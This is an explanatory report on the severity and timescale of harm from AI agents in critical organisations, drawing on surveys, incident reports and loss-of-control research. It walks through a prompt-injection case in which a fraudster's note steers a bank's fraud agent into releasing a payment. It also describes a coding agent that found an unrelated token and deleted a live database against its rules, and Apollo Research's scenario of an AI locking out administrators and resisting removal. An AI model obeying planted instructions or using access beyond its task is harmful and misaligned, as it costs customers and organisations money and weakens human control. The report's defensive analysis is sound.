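# Severity and timescale of harm from AI agents in critical organisations

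## What AI agents do in critical organisations

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans steps and carries them out through software tools, with limited human direction. The model is usually a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Banks, hospitals, regulators and armed forces have begun to let agents work inside their computer systems, where the agents look things up, draft documents and in some cases change records. A mistake by an agent that can change records differs from a bad answer because the harm can start before any person has looked at the case, for example if the agent freezes the wrong account or deletes the wrong file. The agent's role in the organisation and what it can access strongly affect how quickly harm starts, how long it goes unnoticed, how bad it gets and whether anyone can reverse it.

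### Agents, chatbots and older automation

A chatbot produces text, and a person then decides what to do with it. If asked whether a bank transfer looks fraudulent, it gives an opinion but doesn't block or approve the transfer. Conventional automation does act, but it follows rules that somebody wrote in advance. For example, a bank might program its payment system to block every transfer above £10,000 to a payee the customer added that day. The rule will block some legitimate payments, such as those for house purchases, but it will work the same way every time, and an engineer can read it to find out why a payment was blocked.

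An agent gets a goal, and its language model works out the steps as it goes. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from allied countries, lists the usual parts of an agent: the language model, outside tools, data sources, a memory and a planning workflow. Some agents can also start other agents to handle sub-tasks. This design lets an agent deal with cases for which nobody wrote a rule, but it also means that nobody can list beforehand everything the agent will do. The same instruction can lead to different actions on different days, because the model's output varies with chance and with the rest of its input.

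The boundary between AI agents and other automated systems is blurry. *Reckoning with AI Agents* (Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert) summarises a 2025 Oxford symposium whose speakers put the thermostat at one end of a spectrum and the self-driving car near the other. It also describes a proposal by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel to measure agency along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how many effects a system has in the world, and how large), the complexity of its goals, and the range of its tasks. For harm, efficacy probably deserves more attention than it gets. Even if an engineer signs each order, an agent that prepares switching orders for a power grid could do much more harm than a very autonomous agent that can only rearrange a calendar.

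### Which organisations count as critical

A critical organisation is a body whose failure would endanger public safety, essential services, the economy or national security. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri et al., 2026) defines critical infrastructure similarly and names energy, water, transport, communications, healthcare and financial services. Government bodies and armed forces easily fit the definition. AI developers fit less obviously, but they belong because so many other organisations build on their products. For example, 63% of the financial firms in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) run internal workflows on outside models.

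The work is often mundane. In September 2026 the software company Oracle Health launched an agent for hospital nurses that takes spoken notes at the bedside and enters them in the patient's record (Pennic, *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent for Nurses Expands Inpatient EHR Automation*, 2026). The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, is developing an agent to help it monitor about 9,000 small firms that report market transactions (The Paypers, *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*, 2026). Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical but realistic assistant for the energy sector that searches manuals, incident tickets and notes on the grid's layout, then recommends a diagnosis or a switching action to a human operator. An armed force might use an agent to sort maintenance requests, and an AI developer might have agents write and test the code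 for its next model.

### One task from start to finish

Fraud review at a bank shows the mechanics well. Suppose a customer tries to send £4,800 to someone she has never paid before. (The case is invented, and simpler than a real one.)

1. The bank's monitoring software flags the transfer. The flag is the trigger: it starts the agent and supplies the alert along with standing instructions, say, to check whether the payment fits the customer's habits, to hold it if it doesn't, and to write up the case.
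2. The model generates a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format, for the customer's last twelve months of payments. The model can't open the database itself. Ordinary software around it receives the request, checks the agent's permissions, runs the query and returns the result as text.
3. With that text added to its input, the model generates the next request. Did the customer log in from a new phone? Have other customers reported this payee? The loop might run three times or thirty, and up to here the agent has only read things.
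4. The model's output now classes the payment as suspicious, and the next tool call would change the payment's status from "pending" to "held". The bank can set the software to stop at this point and wait for a person.
5. If the call goes through, the record changes. The money stays where it is and the customer gets a message. Other systems that read the status field respond as well, perhaps by raising the risk score on her account.

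Permissions are what the organisation authorises an agent to read, change or trigger, and the software should check them at every tool call. The fraud agent might be allowed to read payment histories and hold a transfer, but not to release money or alter a customer's phone number. Permissions differ from instructions. An agent told not to close accounts will comply most of the time, but it can't close them if it has no access to the function that does so. In TechRadar's *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy*, the technology chief of Basware, a company that sells invoicing software, argues similarly that an invoice agent may need to read a supplier's record, but that this is no reason to let it change the supplier's bank details.

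When human approval is required, the agent cannot continue until a person agrees. The bank could require it for every hold, for holds above some sum, or never. Requiring it for every hold is slow and removes much of the reason for having an agent. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* reports that Hong Kong's securities regulator wants controls in proportion to an application's permissions and possible effects, and does not require a person to approve every output or action. Approval can also happen without real review. The Basware executive says that a reviewer who faces a few hundred recommendations before lunch, with no reasons attached, is clicking rather than reviewing.

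Logging means recording the time, request and result of each tool call, along with the agent's identity and the name of anyone who approved the call. The bank needs the log to find out afterwards which payments the agent held and why. A log does not by itself stop an agent from acting, and the Australian agency and its partners warn that agents' logs grow so long and repetitive that people struggle to find the useful parts.

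### How far deployment has gone

UK finance has unusually detailed numbers. On 26 October 2026 the Bank of England and the FCA published a survey in which 105 firms answered detailed questions about agents. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of them had deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year. Since one firm can run several sorts of agent, the next figures overlap:

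- 80% of firms used agents for decision support, where the agent recommends and a person decides.
- 46% had agents that carry out actions within preset rules.
- 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions.
- 2% had agents that start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time.

The 46% is more relevant to harm than the 2% that made the headlines, because an agent limited by preset rules can still take a permitted action against the wrong customer, and do so many times. Most of these agents seem to do work that doesn't directly involve money. Coding and office-productivity agents were the most common types, and only 16% of firms used agents for automated messages to customers. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected to let agents execute trades, start payments or approve customer outcomes. Elsewhere, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs,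 Citadel and Bridgewater also do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to a Financial Times report that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

Some firms have moved AI agents for fraud review beyond the pilot stage. techUK's *Agents of Change* (2026) describes agentic fraud detection already running in live contact centres. techUK is a trade body for technology companies, so it has an interest in reporting success, but the claim is specific enough to take seriously.

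Surveys of finance with other samples and questions have produced quite different results. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, reported in June that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. This probably doesn't contradict the Bank of England's 2%, because a loosely worded question would count agents that act within preset rules as autonomous. The Cambridge researchers surveyed 352 financial firms around the world and found that 52% were adopting agents, but only 23% had got past the pilot stage. Adoption was lower at established institutions (45%) than at newer financial technology companies (57%). Four of the five most common uses of AI in that survey were back-office jobs. In July and August, Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial groups and their local affiliates. HK01 reported that 30%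 were using agents in their operations, some of them in activities related to trading, that 25% were running pilots, and that 90% had connected AI tools of some kind to internal systems. Such a connection may only allow reading, but an agent can't change anything without one.

The British figures describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out. They also count firms, but exposure depends on how much the agents do and where. AI use in general is heavily concentrated. *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, notes that ten respondents accounted for 62% of all the AI systems that firms rated as highly material to their business. If agent use is similarly concentrated, a serious failure at one of those ten would matter far more than the percentages suggest.

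Healthcare is harder to read. Estimates of how many organisations have deployed agents run from 3% to more than half:

- The consultants McHugh and Higley (2026), in *Four Digital Transformation Lessons for Healthcare Agentic AI*, put it at 3% of health systems.
- A survey of 250 US healthcare leaders found 28%, with another 44% running pilots or proofs of concept, according to TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval*. Imprivata, which sells software for controlling access, paid for it.
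- Black Book Research's *Healthcare Leaders Identify Priorities for Agentic AI Adoption in 2027-2028* (2026) has 52.7% of 182 US operators with at least one live agent workflow. The firm chose its panel deliberately and warns that the result is not a national adoption rate.

Much of the spread must come from differences in who answered and what counted as deployment, since one live workflow in a billing office is a low bar. A survey by the investor Bessemer Venture Partners and the consultancy Bain is more useful here because it separates office work from care. TechTarget's *Health AI offers solid ROI, but threatens workforce cuts* reports that 67% of the survey's respondents had semi- or fully autonomous agents in billing and collection and 49% had them in the front office, against 4% in clinical work. This is hard to reconcile with the estimate by leaders in the Imprivata survey that agents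 take part in about a third of "clinical operational workflows", unless the phrase covers a lot of scheduling and paperwork. Every self-reported count is also suspect, because organisations can't report agents they don't know about. In the Imprivata survey, 72% of respondents said that staff at least occasionally deploy agents without formal approval from the IT department.

The evidence on agents in government, energy and defence is mostly official statements, with few numbers. The Cambridge survey found that 33% of 130 central banks and other financial authorities were piloting AI and 18% had scaled it up, but those figures cover AI of any kind. In a February interview for *Agentic AI raises national resilience questions for governments and enterprises* (Horton, 2026), Tom Pepper, security lead at the UK government's AI Security Institute, said that agents were beginning to make decisions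 and act without continuous human oversight. In May CISA (2026), the US agency for cyber and infrastructure security, described agents as increasingly part of "mission-critical environments". The joint guidance it published that day with the Australian agency and others says that agents are used in critical infrastructure and defence, but not how many there are or what they can change. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks. Either the agents in those environments do minor jobs, or organisations are already using them for riskier tasks than the guidance advises. The surveys above don't show which, because they polled financial and healthcare organisations, and their percentages can't be assumed to apply to a power grid, an army or an AI developer.

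We know more about how the role of AI agents in critical organisations is changing than about how much they do there now. The FCA's *The Mills Review*, published in July, describes financial firms as moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

### Four kinds of failure

Things can go wrong with these agents in four main ways.

- Security incidents and destructive errors: an attacker or a plain mistake turns the agent's access into damage, as when someone hides an instruction in an email and the agent that sorts the mailbox downloads malware.
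- Acting outside authority: the agent does something that nobody authorised, as when an agent with the goal of keeping a server running switches off security updates because they force a restart.
- Correlated failure: several organisations fail together because they share a cause, as when one supplier's faulty update makes several banks miscalculate their risks on the same morning.
- Loss of human skill and judgement: people who stop doing a task slowly lose the ability to do it or to check it, as when fraud analysts who have approved an agent's holds for two years no longer recognise a bad one.

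A single case can belong to more than one of these. The Australian agency and its partners give the example of a company that grants an agent wide write access so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider with no special rights asks the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. This is a security incident, and also a case of an agent following an order from someone with no authority to give it. If other companies bought the same agent with the same default permissions, the trick would work on them too. And if the company's engineers stopped reading firewall logs once the agent arrived, they might take months to discover a deletion that took seconds.

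## How severity and timescale are measured

One number for the speed of a failure like the deleted firewall logs would hide most of what matters, so it helps to time four stretches separately:

- Time to damage runs from the agent's first wrong action to the first serious harm.
- Time to detection runs from the first wrong action until the responsible organisation notices it.
- Time to containment runs from detection until the harmful process stops.
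- Recovery time runs from containment until normal service is back.

Time to damage and time to detection are measured from the same moment. Suppose the missing logs do no serious harm until an intruder exploits the gap six weeks later. An engineer who notices in week two can still restore the logs and close the gap. If the agent had shut down the company's network instead, the damage would have come before anyone could read an alert, and fast detection could only have limited further damage.

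### A simple model of harm

A rough formula ties most of these times to a total:

harm = r × (detection time + containment time) + k × recovery time

Here r is the harm per unit of time while the failure runs, and k is the harm per unit of time from degraded service afterwards. The formula leaves out time to damage because it assumes harm begins with the first wrong action. If there is a delay, it should be subtracted from the running time.

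Two invented examples show how differently the terms can behave.

An agent at a payments company deletes the main database in a few seconds. Alarms go off at once, but the deletion has already finished, so there is nothing left to contain. Engineers need 48 hours to rebuild the service, and each hour of outage costs $200,000. The r term is close to zero, and the k term is 48 × $200,000 = $9.6 million.

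A government agency lets an agent decide 10,000 benefit claims a day. The agent wrongly refuses 50 a day, at a cost of $2,000 each, so r, the daily harm, is $100,000. Wrong refusals look much like correct ones, so the agency takes 540 days to notice. Staff switch the agent off the same afternoon. The r term is 540 × $100,000 = $54 million.

The benefits agent does about $4,200 of harm an hour, one forty-eighth of the hourly cost of the outage caused by the database deletion. But its total passes that of the outage on day 97 and eventually reaches $54 million, more than five times as much. Even that figure is too low, because it assumes that recovery costs nothing. Recovery would require finding 27,000 wrongly refused claims among 5.4 million decisions, and if checking a decision cost $10, checking them all would double the total.

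The two failures also need different remedies. An audit that caught the benefits agent after 30 days would have cut the loss to $3 million. An audit would not have helped the payments company, but a tested backup that restored its service in six hours would have cut its loss to $1.2 million. An organisation that knows the likely size of a failure but not which of these times determines it could easily spend money on the wrong defence.

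Neither r nor k stays constant in practice. A hospital can run on paper for an hour without its records system, but by the third day it has postponed operations and its staff are tired, so each further hour does more harm than the last. As a fault spreads from one system to the next, r rises. Total harm is then the sum of the harm in each hour, not one rate multiplied by one duration, and a delay in detection does more harm than the simple formula predicts.

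### What the model leaves out

A formula in dollars doesn't measure deaths well, so it seems better to count them separately than to add them to the total. If a wrongly refused claimant can't afford insulin, $2,000 doesn't describe the loss. Regulators often put a dollar value on a statistical life, but at $10 million a life, five deaths come to $50 million, slightly less than the loss in the benefits example.

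The formula also fails when losses are irreversible. If the payments company has no backup, recovery never happens, and k × recovery time either grows forever or stops at an arbitrary date chosen by the accountants. A leaked medical record has the same problem, because the disclosure cannot be undone. Paying the benefit claimants their arrears after 18 months would not restore a home that someone lost in the meantime.

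The model also attributes every error to the agent, although people and older software make errors too. Suppose the clerks who used to decide the claims wrongly refused 30 in every 10,000. The agent then adds 20 wrongful refusals a day, which cause $21.6 million of additional harm over 540 days. If the clerks wrongly refused 60, replacing them with the agent reduced the harm. The baseline error rate also affects detection, because an auditor who expects 0.3% of claims to go wrong will need a fairly large sample to see that 0.5% now do.

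Some researchers grade severity without putting a monetary value on it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) uses four criteria: how widely the harm could spread, whether anyone can reverse it, how autonomous the agent is at the point of failure, and whether anyone could detect the problem before harm occurs. It also sorts deployments into four tiers. Healthcare, critical infrastructure and legal systems are "critical" because errors there can do irreversible harm, while financial account management is "high", meaning the harm is serious but recoverable.

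Putting reversibility near the top makes sense, and it fixes the weakest part of the dollar formula. But the grades are too coarse to be very useful. All twelve failures in Syed and colleagues' table of examples are rated critical or high. Healthcare is in the top tier and scheduling is two tiers below, so an agent that schedules cancer operations fits both. They describe the ratings as illustrative judgements that nobody has validated.

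### Apollo Research's three degrees of loss of control

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, has tried to quantify the worst cases. It studied loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found that even the two most widely supported definitions differ. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers any loss of the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition in the International AI Safety Report applies only when there is "no clear path to regaining control". A coding agent that deletes a company's database against instructions could meet the EU definition, read literally, but not the report's, because the company can turn the agent off.

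Stix and colleagues therefore proposed three degrees:

- Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are fairly easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control covers harm that is both maximal and permanent, such as human extinction.

Two measures, severity and persistence, separate the degrees. Severity is how many people an event harms and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, by stopping both the AI system and any process it has already set off. Persistence is therefore close to time to containment. It excludes recovery time, just as halting a row of dominoes in mid-fall doesn't include standing the fallen ones up again.

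One team reviewed 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies to see what researchers mean by loss of control in practice. The team kept passages that described in detail how an AI system could cause an outcome, then dropped those that fitted none of four published definitions. That left 40 scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. Half of these matched a case that somebody had already costed, and the team made rough calculations for the rest. Four of the 12 end in human extinction. The others include two engineered pandemics, two disruptions of critical infrastructure and a large war.

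Stix and colleagues class one infrastructure scenario as bounded, the middle degree. In it, an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow almost to a halt. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery takes a long time.

The costs ran from $30 billion to $550 trillion, so the team used a logarithmic scale:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

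The base-10 logarithm counts powers of ten, so log₁₀ of 1,000 is 3. A cost of $1 scores 0 and a cost of $550 trillion scores 100, so every tenfold increase adds about 6.8 points.

The threshold between deviation and bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion. It comes from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted that sum for inflation. Since log₁₀(1.4 billion) is about 9.146 and log₁₀(550 trillion) is about 14.740, the threshold scores 100 × 9.146 ÷ 14.740, or 62. On the same scale, the invented database deletion scores 47 and the benefits failure 52, so both are well within the deviation range. The benefits failure scores only five points higher even though it cost five times as much.

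### How well the taxonomy holds up

Stix and colleagues plot the 12 scenarios on a graph of severity against persistence, but they use the same cost estimate for both, so the points must fall on a diagonal line. They acknowledge this. Scenarios in the literature include little information about how hard an event would be to stop, and Stix and colleagues argue that the two measures are roughly equivalent for the cases they plotted. That may be true of extinction, but the persistence scores add no independent information, so the graph can't serve as evidence that severe events are also hard to interrupt.

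Severity and persistence can easily diverge in ordinary organisations. The benefits agent did $54 million of damage, but one person could have stopped it in an afternoon. A self-copying program that nobody manages to remove from a government network might do almost no harm for years. On a graph of severity against a real measure of persistence, these two cases would be far from the diagonal, on opposite sides.

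Another weakness is that none of the 12 plotted scenarios falls in the lowest category, deviation. Eight are bounded and four are strict, and the least costly, at $30 billion, scores 71. Stix and colleagues infer that writers on the subject do not count smaller events as loss of control. That may be right, but people who write scenarios about AI disasters tend to choose severe events, and the requirement for a cost estimate narrowed the selection further. The sample also can't show where the lower threshold belongs, because any threshold below $30 billion would have sorted the 12 scenarios in the same way.

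The $1.4 billion threshold is much higher than the $100 million (a score of 54) that the 2011 assessment set for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. If an agent's error blacked out a region and cost $500 million, it would be a national-level event by the infrastructure threshold but a deviation on Apollo's scale, in the same class as an agent that buys groceries without asking. Stix and colleagues say that their boundaries are not exact and that cost may not be the perfect measure. They suggest that later work could score the effect on each person's health or wellbeing instead.

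The scale doesn't include time to detection. They note that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which nobody can say when control was lost, and that small deviations might be early warnings of something worse, but neither idea affects the score. They also left out gradual human disempowerment because it is so uncertain. The scale therefore fits a decisive catastrophe better than an accumulative one made up of many small harms.

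The three degrees are still useful as vocabulary. They discourage people from describing every misbehaving agent as a loss of control, and they give some structure to the team's later advice on where to deploy AI systems and what to let them do. However, the failures that critical organisations are most likely to see all fall into a single class, which covers harm from a few dollars to $1.4 billion.

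### What 272 experts expect by 2030

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent source on how likely these harms are, which neither the formula nor the taxonomy measures. It reports an expert survey that used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, held between September and November 2025. They rated 24 kinds of AI risk. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

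For each risk, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was in the next five years. They did this once for a business-as-usual future and once for a future in which governments and companies take "pragmatic and cost-effective" precautions. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including damage to privacy and democratic norms. Three of them are enough to show how it works:

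| Level | Physical harm | Infrastructure | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Brief local disruption | Under $10,000 |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | For example, a city-wide power cut | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | For example, hospitals unable to function | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | For example, a nationwide internet blackout | $100 million to $10 billion |
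| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | For example, several countries without power | $100 billion or more |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. The study's categories match the four kinds of agent failure only loosely, but the nearest ones are these:

- For security incidents, the category is cyberattacks and weapons. It had a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5 and a 21% chance of catastrophe (95% interval 15.1% to 27.5%), which fell to 12% with precautions. It also includes biological and autonomous weapons, so the 21% is not an estimate for attacks on or by agents.
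- For agents acting outside their authority, it is AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones. The chance of catastrophe was about 17%, and 9% with precautions.
- For correlated failure, it is multi-agent risk, which includes failures that cascade between interacting agents. The experts put catastrophe at 5% or more even with precautions, as they did for all 24 risks.
- For the loss of skill and judgement, it is overreliance and unsafe use, which came 20th of 24 by severity.

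A related category, AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or hacking, had the same mean severity as cyberattacks and weapons and a 21.5% chance of catastrophe. The order of the top five categories means little, because their mean severities differ by only 0.05 points and the intervals overlap heavily. In the experts' ratings of sectors, information, national security and finance were the most vulnerable overall, and healthcare had a median of 4 out of 5 for overreliance.

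Some of the written comments are more informative than the averages. One expert expected many narrow agents, each told to maximise profit or manage a power grid, to cause many smaller failures before 2030, and thought this more likely than a single superintelligent system going wrong. Another said that a coding agent that deletes a table might cost a small company thousands of dollars, while the same error in a national database of airline passengers would cause mayhem.

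### How far to trust the numbers

Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as a summary of what experts believe, and warn against treating them as calibrated frequencies. The team invited 826 people, either directly or through colleagues' referrals, and 163 took part. People who answer a survey about AI risk are probably more worried than those who ignore it. Earlier research found that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do.

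A floor of 5% for every risk is suspicious, because the 24 risks include exposure to toxic content, and it is hard to see how that would kill a million people or cost $100 billion within five years, even without precautions. People who have to divide 100 points among five boxes tend to put a few in each, which could account for much of the floor. The drop from 21% to 12% for cyberattacks is also hard to interpret, because the study didn't specify the precautions and each expert may have imagined different ones.

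The financial scale has a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion, and one expert asked where a loss in that range should go. Apollo's least costly scenario, at $30 billion, falls in that gap. Several other experts wrote that fraud or cybercrime had already passed a catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year, a figure they presumably reached by dividing $100 billion over five years. They were adding up thousands of small crimes. Anyone who pictured a single disaster was answering a different question, so the averages mix answers to both.

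The levels don't equate harms very well either. Level 5 treats a million deaths as equivalent to $100 billion, which implies a value of $100,000 per life, far less than government safety analyses normally use. Saeri and colleagues concede that inescapable authoritarian rule, which is also level 5, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

The severity levels also lack a baseline, as does the harm formula. One expert asked whether to rate absolute harm or harm compared with a world without AI, and gave the example of a statistical estimate of kidney function that works less well for some groups of patients. Some of these patients miss out on transplants and die, but the alternative may be a blood test that their insurance doesn't cover. Another expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year lost a year's work, the loss would reach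 the catastrophic level even if society were thriving.

For these reasons the ratings are better treated as a rough ranking than as probabilities, and even the ranking is shaky for slow harms. Overreliance rose from 20th place to eighth when all the experts, whatever their speciality, could name three risks that most concerned them. Saeri and colleagues suggest that this may reflect how prominent the risk is to non-specialists, or concerns that the severity scale doesn't capture. The second explanation seems at least plausible, because none of the ten kinds of harm is a loss of skill. If a hospital's doctors can no longer check an agent's diagnoses, that doesn't count as harm until a patient suffers, and it doesn't count at all if that happens after September 2030.

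## Security incidents and destructive errors: harm within seconds or days

When an agent deletes a database or leaks a password, investigators can often date the harm to the minute, which they cannot do for a slow loss of skill. A single request to one system may be enough to cause this harm. An outsider can trigger the request by planting instructions in something the agent reads, or send it directly using the agent's stolen credentials. The agent can also send it by mistake, using access it was given.

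### From input to damage

Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a customer's message. It works because a language model receives all its input as one run of text. For example, an agent reviewing a fraud alert at a bank receives the bank's standing instructions, the alert and the result of each database query together. The model has no fully reliable way to distinguish the bank's instructions from text in a payment reference that is worded like an instruction.

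Suppose a bank's fraud agent can read payment histories and hold transfers. A fraudster writes a note to the agent in a field that the payee controls. When the agent requests the payee's details, the software around the model returns the note with them. The model then classes the payment as normal, so the agent doesn't hold it and the money leaves within seconds. The agent's permissions limit the damage; for example, it can't change a phone number, whatever the note says. But nobody broke into a system and every tool call passed its permission check, so the log looks like ordinary work, and the bank may learn of the fraud only when the customer complains days later.

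An agent proves its identity to other systems with credentials, which are passwords or tokens (strings of characters that work like passwords for software). An attacker who has them can send requests in the agent's name without influencing the model, so the rules the organisation wrote for the model don't constrain the attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that the attacker inherits the agent's "excessive privileges", according to ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments*. The attacker could delete everything at once or quietly read files for months. Agents work at all hours and send many requests, so odd activity probably stands out less than it would on a clerk's account. Changing the credentials ends the access, but the attacker keeps anything already copied.

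An agent can make a destructive mistake without an outside attacker being involved. The agent meets an obstacle, the model generates a plausible but wrong fix, and the receiving system carries it out because the credentials are valid. Often the agent has also exceeded its authority, but how fast the damage happens and whether it can be undone depend mainly on what the credentials allow.

### PocketOS: nine seconds to delete, two days to restore

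PocketOS is a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle records for car-rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder described what happened next in a post (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*). He wrote it the following day, before he knew whether anyone could recover the data.

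The agent encountered credentials that didn't match, searched for others, and found a token in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains at Railway, the company that hosts its data, but the token could also delete storage volumes. The agent sent Railway one deletion request, which required no confirmation. Within nine seconds, PocketOS had lost its live database and, as far as Crane could see, the backups Railway kept in the same volume.

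On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from businesses that no longer had any record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the missing data on Sunday. According to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), both chief executives say the recovery took about 30 minutes once they were in contact.

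The damage therefore took seconds, and it was detected within ten minutes, by which time Crane had raised the alarm publicly. Recovery took about two days, nearly all of it spent waiting. Crane's account of the wait is inconsistent, because he quotes an early reply from Railway's chief executive and then complains that the chief executive hasn't responded publicly. Either way, a working emergency contact would probably have saved PocketOS far more time than faster detection.

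Crane wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything. Abdelwahab replied for Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that customers can limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but that the token in this incident covered the whole account. He concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. Both seem partly right. A token limited to the staging environment couldn't have touched the live data, but PocketOS wanted a token that could only change domains, and Abdelwahab mentions no ordinary token of that kind.

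They disagree about the backups too. Crane, relying on Railway's documentation, said that deleting the volume had destroyed them. Abdelwahab said that the deletion made them look unavailable, and that Railway keeps further copies at another site in case of disaster. The recovery supports Railway's account, but for a customer who can't see any backups and gets no answer for 30 hours, the effect is much the same as having none.

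The missing safeguard was known before the PocketOS case. Railway delayed deletions made through its website for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but it carried out deletion requests from software at once. After another customer lost a volume on 13 April, a Railway employee explained this difference in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on the company's help forum, and described deletions requested by software as immediate and permanent. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to software requests only after the PocketOS case. It is unclear whether the earlier customer's data could also have been recovered, or whether recovery required a viral post.

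Crane also published what he called the agent's confession, a list of the rules it had broken. The list is weak evidence about the cause, because a model asked to explain a disaster generates a plausible explanation from the text it has, which here probably included the rules and an angry question. It does suggest that the agent was given written instructions against destructive commands and that they didn't prevent the deletion.

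### Two months on a US defence network

The defence case unfolded more slowly and is much less certain. On 29 October 2026, WIRED, citing unnamed sources, reported that a contractor for the consultancy Accenture had connected a sensitive Pentagon system to a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent then ran on a Defense Department network for two months, according to Constantin's (2026) summary of the report, *Accenture contractor’s Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network*. Constantin's outlet, TNW, has not verified the story. Two other summaries, The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* and IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System Used*, also rely on WIRED, so they don't independently confirm it.

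Several intelligence agencies use the system, which holds sensitive but unclassified information. WIRED's sources say the contractor gave the agent their own login so that it could write code and set up cloud servers. This gave it administrative access and let it bypass the normal login controls. The agent needed the internet for its work, and it appears to have sent the login details, passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. The US standards agency NIST had flagged that site as high-risk because of a flaw that could let attackers steer a coding agent into stealing credentials. If the account is accurate, the contractor exposed the network to both prompt injection and credential theft.

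IBTimes UK notes that there is no public evidence that anyone exploited the flaw, and The Vanguard USA reports that WIRED found no indication that hackers entered a classified system. The reports describe exposure, which is serious on a defence network, but don't establish that it caused harm. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations to be "without merit", but it hasn't named the investigators or made clear whether it denies the connection itself. The Defense Department doesn't comment on its networks.

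Time to damage can't be calculated for this case, because nobody has identified any damage. Detection may have taken as long as two months, and anyone who obtained the passwords could have used them until somebody changed them. Resetting a password is quick, but nobody can recall a network map, and rearranging a military network until the map is useless would take a lot of work.

WIRED's sources also say that Accenture did not tell the government at first. Federal contractors must report many kinds of cyber incident within 72 hours, though no public finding establishes whether that duty applied here. Matt Triner, founder of the IT consultancy Hunter Strategy, told WIRED that an incident like this would need reporting, but that contractors can fear losing contracts if they disclose a breach. If a contractor doesn't report a leak, the government can't act to close it, and incident statistics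 are incomplete.

### Knight Capital: $460 million in 45 minutes

Neither PocketOS nor the Pentagon case comes with a large measured loss. The trading firm Knight Capital does, and it involved no AI. On 1 August 2012 Knight, which accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million through a fault in conventional software that had valid access to the markets. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out the sequence in an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013):

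1. Knight's order router took customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. In late July staff installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one.
2. The eighth server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had once turned this function on.
3. The old function had originally stopped once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the part that counted completed trades, and it never retested the rest.
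4. On 1 August, orders that reached the eighth server turned on the old function, which kept sending new orders to the exchanges with nothing to stop it.

Knight's router produced over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million per minute of the failure.

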